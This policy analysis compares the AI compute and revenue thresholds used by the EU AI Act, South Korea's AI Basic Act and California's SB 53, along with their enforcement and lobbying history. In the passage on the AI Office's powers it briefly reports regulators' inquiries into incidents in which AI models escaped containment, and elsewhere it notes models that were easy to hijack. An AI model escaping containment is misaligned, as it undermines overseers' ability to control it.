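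Lowering the threshold helps only temporarily, because algorithms will keep improving, and McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research. A lower threshold will also cover more models that pose little risk. Heim and Koessler suggest limiting that harm by matching the cost of a duty to the quality of the test, so that a crude measure such as compute triggers only fairly cheap duties. They also point out that regulators have reason to lower the threshold as better algorithms make smaller runs more dangerous, and to raise it as cheaper computing lets smaller companies train models that cross it.

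A training-cost threshold would have worked no better for the Claude models. Efficient training reduces both cost and the number of operations, and falling chip prices reduce cost further. A revenue threshold would work better for a company that trains efficient models and sells them successfully, because its revenue will still be high. But the American state laws apply their revenue test only above 10^26 operations, so the test cannot bring in a developer whose models all fall below that threshold.

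### Measures that follow capability more closely

Regulators could try to measure capability or risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold. Compute is the easiest to measure and the least informative about risk. A capability threshold, such as the ability to help effectively with a cyberattack, is more informative but requires tests. A risk threshold would limit the probability of a given amount of harm, which is what regulators ultimately care about. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than about once in a billion flight-hours.

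Aviation regulators can draw on long experience with aircraft and their parts, but estimates of the risks from advanced AI are still highly unreliable. A company that had to stay under a risk limit would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether a model is safe to develop or release, with compute as the initial filter. Capability tests cannot easily replace this filter, because officials need to know which models to test, and a developer cannot test a model before training it.

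Effective compute, a measure between compute and capability, adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. If new methods make training twice as efficient, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations counts as 10^26. An early draft of SB 1047 took a similar approach. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the May 2024 version covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test could have covered this year's more efficient Claude models. The final bill replaced it with fixed figures for compute and cost, which developers could apply without predicting how well their models would perform.

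AI companies have recently proposed another measure, pre-training loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after its main training run. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in algorithms and data. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would pass each limit only after reaching a specified milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

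Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast a model's strength, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Loss also depends on the text the model has to predict, so a regulator could compare two developers only if both used the same test text. And while a developer can forecast its loss from smaller runs, a regulator could not tell from a cloud company's rental records whether the forecast was honest.

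## Legal tradition: regulating a product or regulating a company

A safety law can attach its duties to a dangerous product or to the organization that makes it. Rules for toys apply to every toy on sale, whatever the size of its maker. Banking rules apply to banks and are stricter for the largest ones. If European lawmakers think of an AI model as something like a toy, and Americans think of its developer as something like a bank, that would explain why the EU's test is based on the model, while the test for the heaviest American duties is based on the company.

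There is good evidence for the European half of this explanation. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that the AI Act builds on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system for product-safety law. Under this system, a manufacturer must ensure that a product meets safety requirements before placing it on the market, and may then sell it throughout the EU. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2024) gives the Act's purpose as improving the internal market through uniform rules for developing AI and placing it on the market. Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated version, classifies a model by its capabilities, its impact and the computation used to train it, with no test of the provider's size.

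California applies both its revenue test and the main duty that depends on it to the company. That duty is to have a safety framework, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as a company-wide plan for managing catastrophic risk. The EU applies the corresponding duties to each systemic-risk model.

### Three developers under three laws

Three invented developers show how much this difference matters. Each has trained one general-purpose language model and offers it in the EU, South Korea and California. Alder used 3 × 10^25 operations and had $2 billion in revenue last year. Birch and Cedar each used 2 × 10^26 operations, but Birch had $50 million in revenue and Cedar had $5 billion.

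| Developer | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: 3 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk; all four stricter duties | No safety duties for high-performance AI | Not a frontier developer |
| Birch: 2 × 10^26 operations, $50 million | Presumed systemic risk; all four stricter duties | Safety duties, if the system also meets the two further conditions | Frontier developer; lighter duties only |
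| Cedar: 2 × 10^26 operations, $5 billion | Presumed systemic risk; all four stricter duties | Safety duties, if the system also meets the two further conditions | Large frontier developer; lighter and heavier duties |

In the EU, all three companies have the same four duties, from evaluating the model to protecting it against theft, and only their maximum fines differ. The maximum is 3% of yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is $60 million for Alder and $150 million for Cedar. For Birch it is $1.5 million, so the €15 million maximum applies, roughly a third of Birch's yearly revenue.

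Each developer could try to rebut the presumption. Alder has the best chance, because its model is three times over the threshold while the others are twenty times over. But Alder would need to show that its model is well behind the leading ones, and it may not be. Anthropic's December announcement showed that a model trained with less than 10^26 operations can be at the frontier.

South Korea does not consider revenue when it assigns safety duties, so Birch and Cedar get the same result. Both companies must manage their systems' risks and report to the ministry only if those systems use state-of-the-art technology and pose broad and significant risks. Alder has no such duties, however dangerous its model is, because the ministry cannot designate a system below 10^26.

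Only California treats Birch and Cedar differently. Cedar needs a safety framework and faces civil penalties, while Birch mainly has to publish basic facts about its model and report critical incidents. If Cedar bought Birch, Birch would become a large frontier developer even with the same model and staff, because California counts the revenue of affiliates.

Alder is not a frontier developer under California law, despite its $2 billion in revenue. It would become a large frontier developer if it trained a new model above the compute threshold, or if it trained its existing model with more than 7 × 10^25 additional operations.

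California leaves Alder out because its compute threshold is ten times the EU's. If the threshold were 10^25, Alder would have all the heavier duties. Legal tradition does not explain this difference, since both laws start by applying a compute figure to the model. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53's thresholds as both developer-based and model-based. But legal tradition might explain why Birch, a small company with a very large model, has all the stricter duties in Europe and few of them in California.

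### European size tests and American product tests

European lawmakers take company size into account in other digital laws. The Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms use their market power, applies to companies based on their turnover or market value, together with their user numbers. The Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other risks online, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

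These laws use company size as a test because the problems they address depend on it. A platform with few users and little money cannot dominate a market. Turnover would be a poor way to find dangerous AI models, because a developer with few customers can still train one. The Digital Markets Act therefore shows that the EU is willing to use financial tests, but not that it should have used one for AI models.

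The AI Act's chapter on models also departs from ordinary product law. Its central concept, systemic risk, comes from finance, where, as Carey explains, it means the danger that a whole system will break down, not just one part. The Digital Services Act had already applied the term to very large platforms, and American banking law treats banks with at least $250 billion in assets as systemically important. The AI Act applies this concept, taken from laws that single out large institutions, to models regardless of who made them. Its drafters could easily have borrowed a size test as well.

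Company size matters elsewhere in the Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the fines for model providers on worldwide turnover. Other provisions make compliance easier for small firms, and in July 2026 the European Union extended several of them to "small mid-caps", companies too large for the official definition of a small or medium-sized business. When national authorities fine a small mid-cap under the Act's general penalty rules, the maximum for many violations is now a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower.

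The amendments did not extend this relief to providers of general-purpose models, whose maximum fine is still the higher of the two amounts. They also did not change the 10^25 presumption. Although legislators were rewriting the Act partly to help smaller companies, they changed nothing for a developer like Birch. This is some of the best evidence that European legislators take a product-safety approach out of habit, although they may not have considered such a developer.

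American law also regulates many products directly. Rules for medicines apply to each drug, whatever the size of its manufacturer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the threshold in Executive Order 14110 the first "living example" of a compute threshold, and it had no company test either. But American lawmakers exempt small companies from many other rules. Businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue, for example, can be exempt from record-keeping duties under federal labor law. A Texas AI bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have exempted small businesses from its rules against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators in both places have long experience with both kinds of test.

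### The case for regulating the developer

The most detailed argument for a company test appeared in July 2025, less than three months before California enacted SB 53. The Carnegie paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. It offers this wording as an illustration and leaves open the developers' duties, which could range from publishing safety information to oversight as strict as that of nuclear power plants.

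Ball and Ramakrishnan compare industries within the United States. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and once a drug has left the factory, its manufacturer rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous. It therefore makes sense to approve each product. Financial products change quickly, and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, which is why much of the law is about supervising banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI resembles finance because developers keep changing their models after release and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate them.

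They also point to dangers that a rule about individual models would miss:

- A foreign government could steal a developer's secret algorithm and use it to train powerful models of its own.
- A disloyal employee could sabotage the systems a developer relies on for safety.
- Two models could be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent and the other is weaker but has dangerous knowledge of biology.

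A law with a model-based test must also define what counts as a model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so the law would have to state which of these changes create a new model with new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require the company to report regularly on any dangerous new abilities in anything it is training, storing or running.

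Counting compute raises similar problems. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, the law has to specify whether the lost work counts. A harder case arises when a covered model invents a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions can be answered, but they expect states to answer them differently. The European Commission answered several in its guidelines that same month, so the problem seems manageable where one regulator can issue detailed guidance for everyone.

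Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies so that none reaches $1 billion. They reply that American law can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to cheap models from developers far below the threshold. They argue that the leading developers would still need rules of their own, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

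No direct published reply to the paper is known. Three weeks before it appeared, however, Bommasani and colleagues warned in the California Report that small organizations can develop influential and potentially risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A $1 billion spending threshold could miss such a developer, as could a revenue threshold.

Another criticism of every test based on inputs is that inputs are only a proxy for capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore defines frontier AI by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. A company's research budget is also an input, and it reveals less about any particular model than that model's training compute does. But a budget could still identify a developer whose efficient models all fall below a compute threshold, and this has become more useful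 since Anthropic's announcement.

For several years the choice made little practical difference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that progress depended on ever larger training runs, which needed scarce chips and energy, so regulators could track which companies were conducting them. A threshold for large models was in effect also a threshold for large companies. That is less true once smaller, more efficient training runs can produce leading models.

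SB 53 does not put the Carnegie proposal into practice. If Birch spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI research in a year, the proposal would apply to Birch in full, but SB 53 would impose only its lighter duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise that they think could be a sensible intermediate step. The trigger would combine a training run above 10^26 operations with a minimum level of company spending, and the duties would cover the developer's activities as a whole. California's SB 53 has much the same structure but uses revenue instead of spending. Michigan's pending House Bill 4668 is closer to their main proposal because, as the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes, it relies on spending and has no compute threshold.

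Interest in the financial model has continued. An article in Lawfare proposes an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, like the rules that govern American securities firms. Congress would still have to define a frontier developer, so a law that regulates companies also needs a test for which ones it covers.

### What the California Report advised

Governor Newsom asked for the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report takes no position on any bill. It advises legislators to choose a threshold that fits the aim of the law. A law meant to spare startups could use revenue or the number of employees. A law against misuse could use tests of whether models have abilities that criminals would want, and a law concerned with large-scale disruption could use a measure of how widely people depend on a model.

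They distinguish four types of threshold.

| What the threshold describes | Possible AI test | Example from another field | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, or revenue | US businesses with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs | Generally undesirable unless it takes account of how the AI industry works |
| The cost of development | Training compute, or money spent on it | US industrial plants need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Should not be used alone; compute may work best as an initial filter |
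| The model | Results on tests of finding software flaws | US children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but it is unclear which tests are trustworthy enough |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's threshold for very large online platforms | Promising, but developers may not know how many people use their models |

Bommasani and colleagues warn that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss leading AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. Such thresholds could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Among cost measures, Bommasani and colleagues prefer compute to money, because monetary costs are difficult to compare between developers.

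The table classes training compute as a cost, while Ball and Ramakrishnan treat it as a property of the model. Both descriptions are reasonable, which complicates the explanation from legal tradition. A typical product rule limits something in the product itself, such as the lead in a toy, whereas a compute figure records what went into making the model. The AI Act's underlying definition, which concerns what a model can do, is closer to ordinary product law than the 10^25 figure that usually decides whether a model meets it.

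According to Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California Report, and Phillips-Robins, SB 53 states that it draws on the report's principles. The law follows the report's advice on compute fairly closely. Most of its requirements also depend on a second test, and the state must review the thresholds every year. The Institute for Law & AI had also stressed, in comments on a draft of the report, that compute thresholds can become obsolete.

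SB 53 departs from the advice on company size. It uses total revenue, a conventional business measure that doesn't separate AI from a company's other sales. The compute threshold corrects one of the two errors that Bommasani and colleagues describe, because a supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales has no duties unless it trains a very large model. The other error remains, because a small developer of a powerful model is exempt from the heavier duties.

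A developer can also fall below the compute threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of DeepSeek's late-2025 models, which SB 53 would not have covered, although US government tests showed they were far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Testing the models might have caught this weakness, but the law uses neither test results nor user numbers as a trigger.

Even so, the revenue test is consistent with the more general advice to match the threshold to its purpose. Legislators added the test in July 2025, a month after the California Report appeared, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested using revenue for that purpose.

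### Purpose and habit

A rule's purpose predicts its trigger better than its country of origin does. Lawmakers in the EU, South Korea, Washington and California have all used compute when they were concerned about what an AI model might do. Europeans have been as ready as Americans to measure the company instead when the concern was market power or a company's ability to bear a burden. South Korea uses both approaches in one law, where revenue helps decide which foreign companies need a local representative.

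The EU and California therefore differ mostly because SB 53 has an additional aim. It uses compute to identify dangerous models, as the EU does, but it also uses revenue to spare small companies.

Legal tradition could still help explain why California exempts small developers from most duties and the EU does not. Product-safety law does not normally let a small manufacturer sell something less safe, and the AI Act gives Birch the same duties as Cedar. The weight of the duties cannot explain the difference, because the EU's duties are heavier and a small company would need relief from them more. Another possible reason is that California is home to many of the startups that benefit from the exemption.

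## Who enforces the thresholds and who can change them

A trigger has to suit the people who enforce it, but differences in enforcement capacity at best partly explain why American states use a revenue test and the EU does not. The EU has the more capable enforcer, though it is short of staff. But the revenue test gives a state attorney general little help, because the state must still prove that a model passed 10^26 operations.

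### The AI Office

The European Commission has enforced the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, officials can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these are not enough, or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets officials evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under Article 93, they can require the provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. If a provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

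The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

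The maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover also applies to a provider that refuses access or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for these violations, but the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 101 does not include one. These fines matter for the compute threshold because the Commission depends on providers to report their own figures. A company with $20 billion in turnover that deliberately or carelessly understated its compute could be fined up to $600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

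The office has few people to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the whole AI Office at 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

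Outsiders can make up for some of the shortage. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, national authorities can ask the Commission to act, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. The AI Office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and the scientific panel. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

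The office has begun to use its powers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 25, reports that the office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents in which models escaped containment. Officials asked about every such incident, whether it affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its safety and security practices. None of the questions described there concerned training compute.

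Compute may be among the easier things for these officials to judge, because the Commission has published rules for counting it. They have less guidance for deciding whether a model is safe enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested official standards for general-purpose models and points companies to the code of practice instead. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still partly define safety by their own criteria, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these choices so that officials can at least see them. Hungary has proposed a more direct approach, with EU safety teams placed inside the leading laboratories.

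### The state enforcers

The American state laws divide the work between an agency that receives reports and an attorney general who can sue.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
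| Fines or sues | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Can change the compute threshold | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |

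None of the state agencies specializes in AI. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. The states' penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. For the company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

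Under California's law, the emergency office and the attorney general mostly collect information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, explains that the emergency office reviews incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Only staff who need the summaries may see them. From January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report on incidents, without naming the companies. The attorney general receives whistleblower reports and publishes a similar summary of them. The act gives neither of them the Commission's power to test a model or keep it off the market.

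Illinois makes developers pay for some of the expertise the state lacks. Its emergency agency will charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, and these developers must also pay for the yearly audits. Latham & Watkins explain that the auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, and can see any material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The revenue test limits the fees and audits to companies that can probably afford them. Qualified auditors may be scarce at first, because few financial auditors know much about AI safety and few safety researchers have experience with formal audits.

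### Checking a compute figure

No regulator is publicly known to have independently checked a developer's compute figure. The EU comes closest to having a procedure for this, because Article 91 lets officials request the records behind the compute estimate in a provider's notice.

Suppose a provider claims that it trained a dense language model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that would take 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. If the provider really used 18 trillion tokens, the total was 1.08 × 10^25, which is above it. Officials with access to the finished model could count its parameters, but they could not directly tell how many tokens it was trained on. They would need the training logs, which they could compare with the number of chips the provider used and how long it used them.

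Even with deep access to models, the AI Office still depends on a company's records. Article 91 lets it request information from the model's provider, but not from a cloud company that merely rented out the chips. The threat of a large fine for false information may be the best safeguard. A provider that underreports its compute also risks an employee telling the AI Office.

An open letter to EU leaders in November argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify their claims, including those about compute, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Three civil society groups wrote the letter, and two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want firmer enforcement, so they have some reason to stress what the EU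 cannot yet do, but the lack of any known compute check supports their point.

California gets less information for enforcing its threshold. A frontier developer's public report on a new model does not have to state the model's training compute. A developer that believes its model is below 10^26 does not have to report anything about the model or show the state its calculation. The act's whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would not protect every employee who knew the true figure. An engineer who only tracks the company's chips, for example, might not qualify.

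The revenue test does not fill this gap, and it gives California's attorney general a second fact to prove, although an easy one. If the attorney general suspected a company with $3 billion in revenue of training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations without publishing a safety framework, the state could quickly prove the revenue from the company's accounts. But if the company replied that it had used only 9 × 10^25 operations, the state would have to prove otherwise with logs and expert witnesses, just as it would if the law used compute alone.

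### How well capacity explains the difference

A revenue test reduces the number of companies an attorney general has to watch. In California, only large frontier developers can face civil penalties, so the state can ignore smaller companies when looking for cases to bring. The test will save more work as training gets cheaper and smaller companies exceed the compute threshold.

But there is no sign that California's legislators chose revenue for this reason. Their stated aim was to spare smaller companies, and the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not mention the attorney general's workload or the difficulty of proving a compute figure.

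The committee's list of changes also suggests that California's weak enforcement was partly a choice. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million and let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. As part of the same effort to answer objections, legislators removed the audits and the attorney general's power to adjust coverage, and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. The limited powers were therefore not a fixed condition that the drafters had to design their trigger around.

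The timing raises a similar doubt about the European side of the explanation. Negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, before the AI Office existed. They were designing the Commission's enforcement powers at the same time, so they could expect a central regulator but could not know how many technical staff it would have. They may have relied on the enforcer they hoped to create, but that is a weaker claim than saying capacity came first.

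South Korea does not fit this explanation well. Its safety duties have no revenue test, although its maximum fine is only about $20,000 and its ministry is not yet imposing fines. Executive Order 14110 also used compute alone, and the Department of Commerce was not an established AI regulator when Biden issued it. So a government can adopt a compute threshold without a financial test even if it lacks a strong enforcer.

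Regulators' capacity is a better explanation for the exceptions. The EU's procedures for rebutting the presumption and for designating smaller models both require officials who can assess evidence about a model's abilities. The American state laws have no equivalent, and a small team in an emergency agency would probably struggle to run one. South Korea's ministry also has to make technical judgments about the state of the art and the level of risk.

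### Who can change the number

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so it can change the number without reopening the whole Act. The word "shall" makes updating a duty, although it is up to the Commission to decide when an update is necessary. Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and the change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

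The European Commission says in its published answers about the Act that it could adjust the figure, add thresholds, or do both. For example, it might keep a low figure for models trained on biological data and choose a higher one for everything else. It probably could not use a delegated act to exempt companies with low revenue, because Article 51's examples of reasons for an update are better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which are unrelated to a company's sales. An exemption like California's would probably need a new law.

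California's officials can recommend changes to the thresholds but can't make them. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. If legislators act on the first recommendations during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. New York and Illinois also put their thresholds in their statutes, and no known provision in either law lets an official change them.

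The state legislatures decide which developers must comply, but they let agencies update how those developers may do so. California's emergency office can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet conditions set in the act. Latham & Watkins describe a similar provision in Illinois, where a developer can satisfy the state law by following federal rules that the state agency considers substantially equivalent.

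### The dispute over 10^25

France and Germany already wanted the EU to raise its threshold before the Commission had any power to enforce it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the two governments hoped a higher figure would ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief EU governments on an update that September, and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules.

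The amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2026 did not change the threshold. The Commission included a review of the figure among its internal priorities for the year, but LexisNexis reports that the top priority was the regulation on enforcement procedures, which the Commission adopted in July. Officials may have thought it more urgent to be able to investigate companies than to review which companies the threshold should cover.

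By April the Commission had not promised the update that experts and EU governments wanted, and Bertuzzi called this an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's consolidated text of July 27 and had not changed when enforcement began six days later. The Commission's account of the scientific panel's November meeting lists evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control as the panel's first areas of work, and does not mention the threshold. As of early December 2026, there is no known delegated act changing the threshold, although the Commission still describes it as under review.

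The case for a higher figure is that 10^25 now covers many models that are well behind the best. A single increase would relieve all their providers, instead of making each one rebut the presumption separately. It would also let the AI Office's small staff concentrate on fewer companies. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that favors active enforcement, who wants officials to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. But Touzet was talking about enforcement priorities, which officials can set without changing the threshold.

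A large increase in the EU threshold is harder to justify now that Anthropic has announced that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. Raising it to 10^26, to match South Korea and the American states, would remove all of these models from the presumption, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one. An office with fewer than 40 people in its safety team should be wary of taking on that work. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 leaves more of the burden on providers.

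### Whether a power to update is enough

A power to update the threshold without passing a new law should make lawmakers more willing to rely on compute alone, because they know any figure they choose will become outdated. The AI Act's drafters evidently reasoned this way, since they called 10^25 an initial threshold and told the Commission to adjust it.

The Commission has had the power to change the threshold by delegated act since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but it has not used it, so the European figure has been as fixed as California's. The delay is understandable because there are good arguments for both raising and lowering the number. Companies also need some predictability, since they plan large training runs months ahead and have to know which rules will apply. For now, a developer that wants relief from an outdated threshold has to use the rebuttal procedure.

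American lawmakers have put financial tests and powers to update thresholds or definitions in the same bills. SB 1047 combined a training-cost threshold with an agency's power to replace its compute figures. The earlier version of SB 53 had a revenue threshold of $100 million and gave the attorney general power over definitions. In Congress, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise thresholds that include revenue and spending. These combinations suggest that legislators did not add financial tests only because nobody could update the compute figure.

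A revenue test has one advantage over an official's power to change the threshold, because it automatically spares small companies as chips get cheaper. But it cannot cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only the state legislatures can lower that number.

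## How industry structure and lobbying shaped the tests

If industry structure explains the American cost and revenue tests, they should appear mainly where many startups and investors fear a new law, and legislators should add or raise them after companies object. The timing in California fits this explanation well, but the record does not show startups asking for a revenue test, and some of the largest trade associations argued against one.

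### How the money tests entered California's bills

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. An early version of each bill used only a compute threshold, and a later version added a dollar threshold.

| Version | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Enough compute to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 | None |
| SB 1047, July 2024 | 10^26 | Training compute costing over $100 million |
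| SB 53, early July 2025 | 10^26 | None |
| SB 53, committee amendments of July 2025 | 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $100 million, for all duties |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties |

Wiener used the training-cost test to answer critics of SB 1047. "This is not about smaller AI models," he said, as Fortune (2024) reported on July 2. At the time, no model had reached the test's $100 million threshold. Meta and Google still opposed the bill. They wanted the law to target people who misuse AI systems rather than developers, so changing the cost figure was unlikely to satisfy them.

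Y Combinator, which funds and advises new startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned against the bill that summer on behalf of smaller companies. According to Fortune (2024), a16z published an open letter saying the bill would stifle open-source AI, and Wiener accused both organizations of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". In a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, a partner described startups, founders and investors as blindsided. The firm also warned that developers would have to fund a new state regulator through fees and fines, and that anyone who misrepresented a model to the regulator could be jailed for perjury.

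The $100 million test could not resolve the complaint about open-source AI, because exempting small developers does not protect small companies that depend on large ones. A startup that builds on a free model from Meta may never spend close to $100 million on training, but it would suffer if legal risk led Meta to stop releasing such models.

Legislators responded to a16z's other complaints. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August they had replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropped the proposed regulator. The final bill still provided for a Board of Frontier Models within an existing state agency. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its possible harms, though it remained wary of overly broad enforcement. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

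When SB 53 reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, it had no financial threshold but already gave small companies some protection. The bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer from 2027. If the attorney general found that less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to report to the legislature rather than add them to the definition.

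Amendments by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to the compute threshold. In its July analysis, the committee gave two reasons. It wanted "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the California Report had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. The first reason is more convincing, because a revenue test can only remove developers that the compute threshold has already caught, which does little to correct the imperfection.

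The revenue test may not have spared any startup at the time. Before the amendments, the bill's findings stated that a threshold of 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The amendments removed that statement and added the revenue test. If that statement was true, the test mattered mainly for the future. The committee's analysis cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much training compute as models did in 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. Legislators who expected such growth could also expect smaller companies to pass 10^26 after the leading ones did. The test may also have helped Wiener politically by giving him an immediate answer to the charge that had followed SB 1047.

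The committee took its $100 million revenue threshold from Anthropic, which had published a proposal for transparency rules on July 7, nine days before the hearing. Anthropic had also proposed an alternative test of about $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital. The committee used only the revenue test, so the bill would not have covered a laboratory with billions in investment and no sales.

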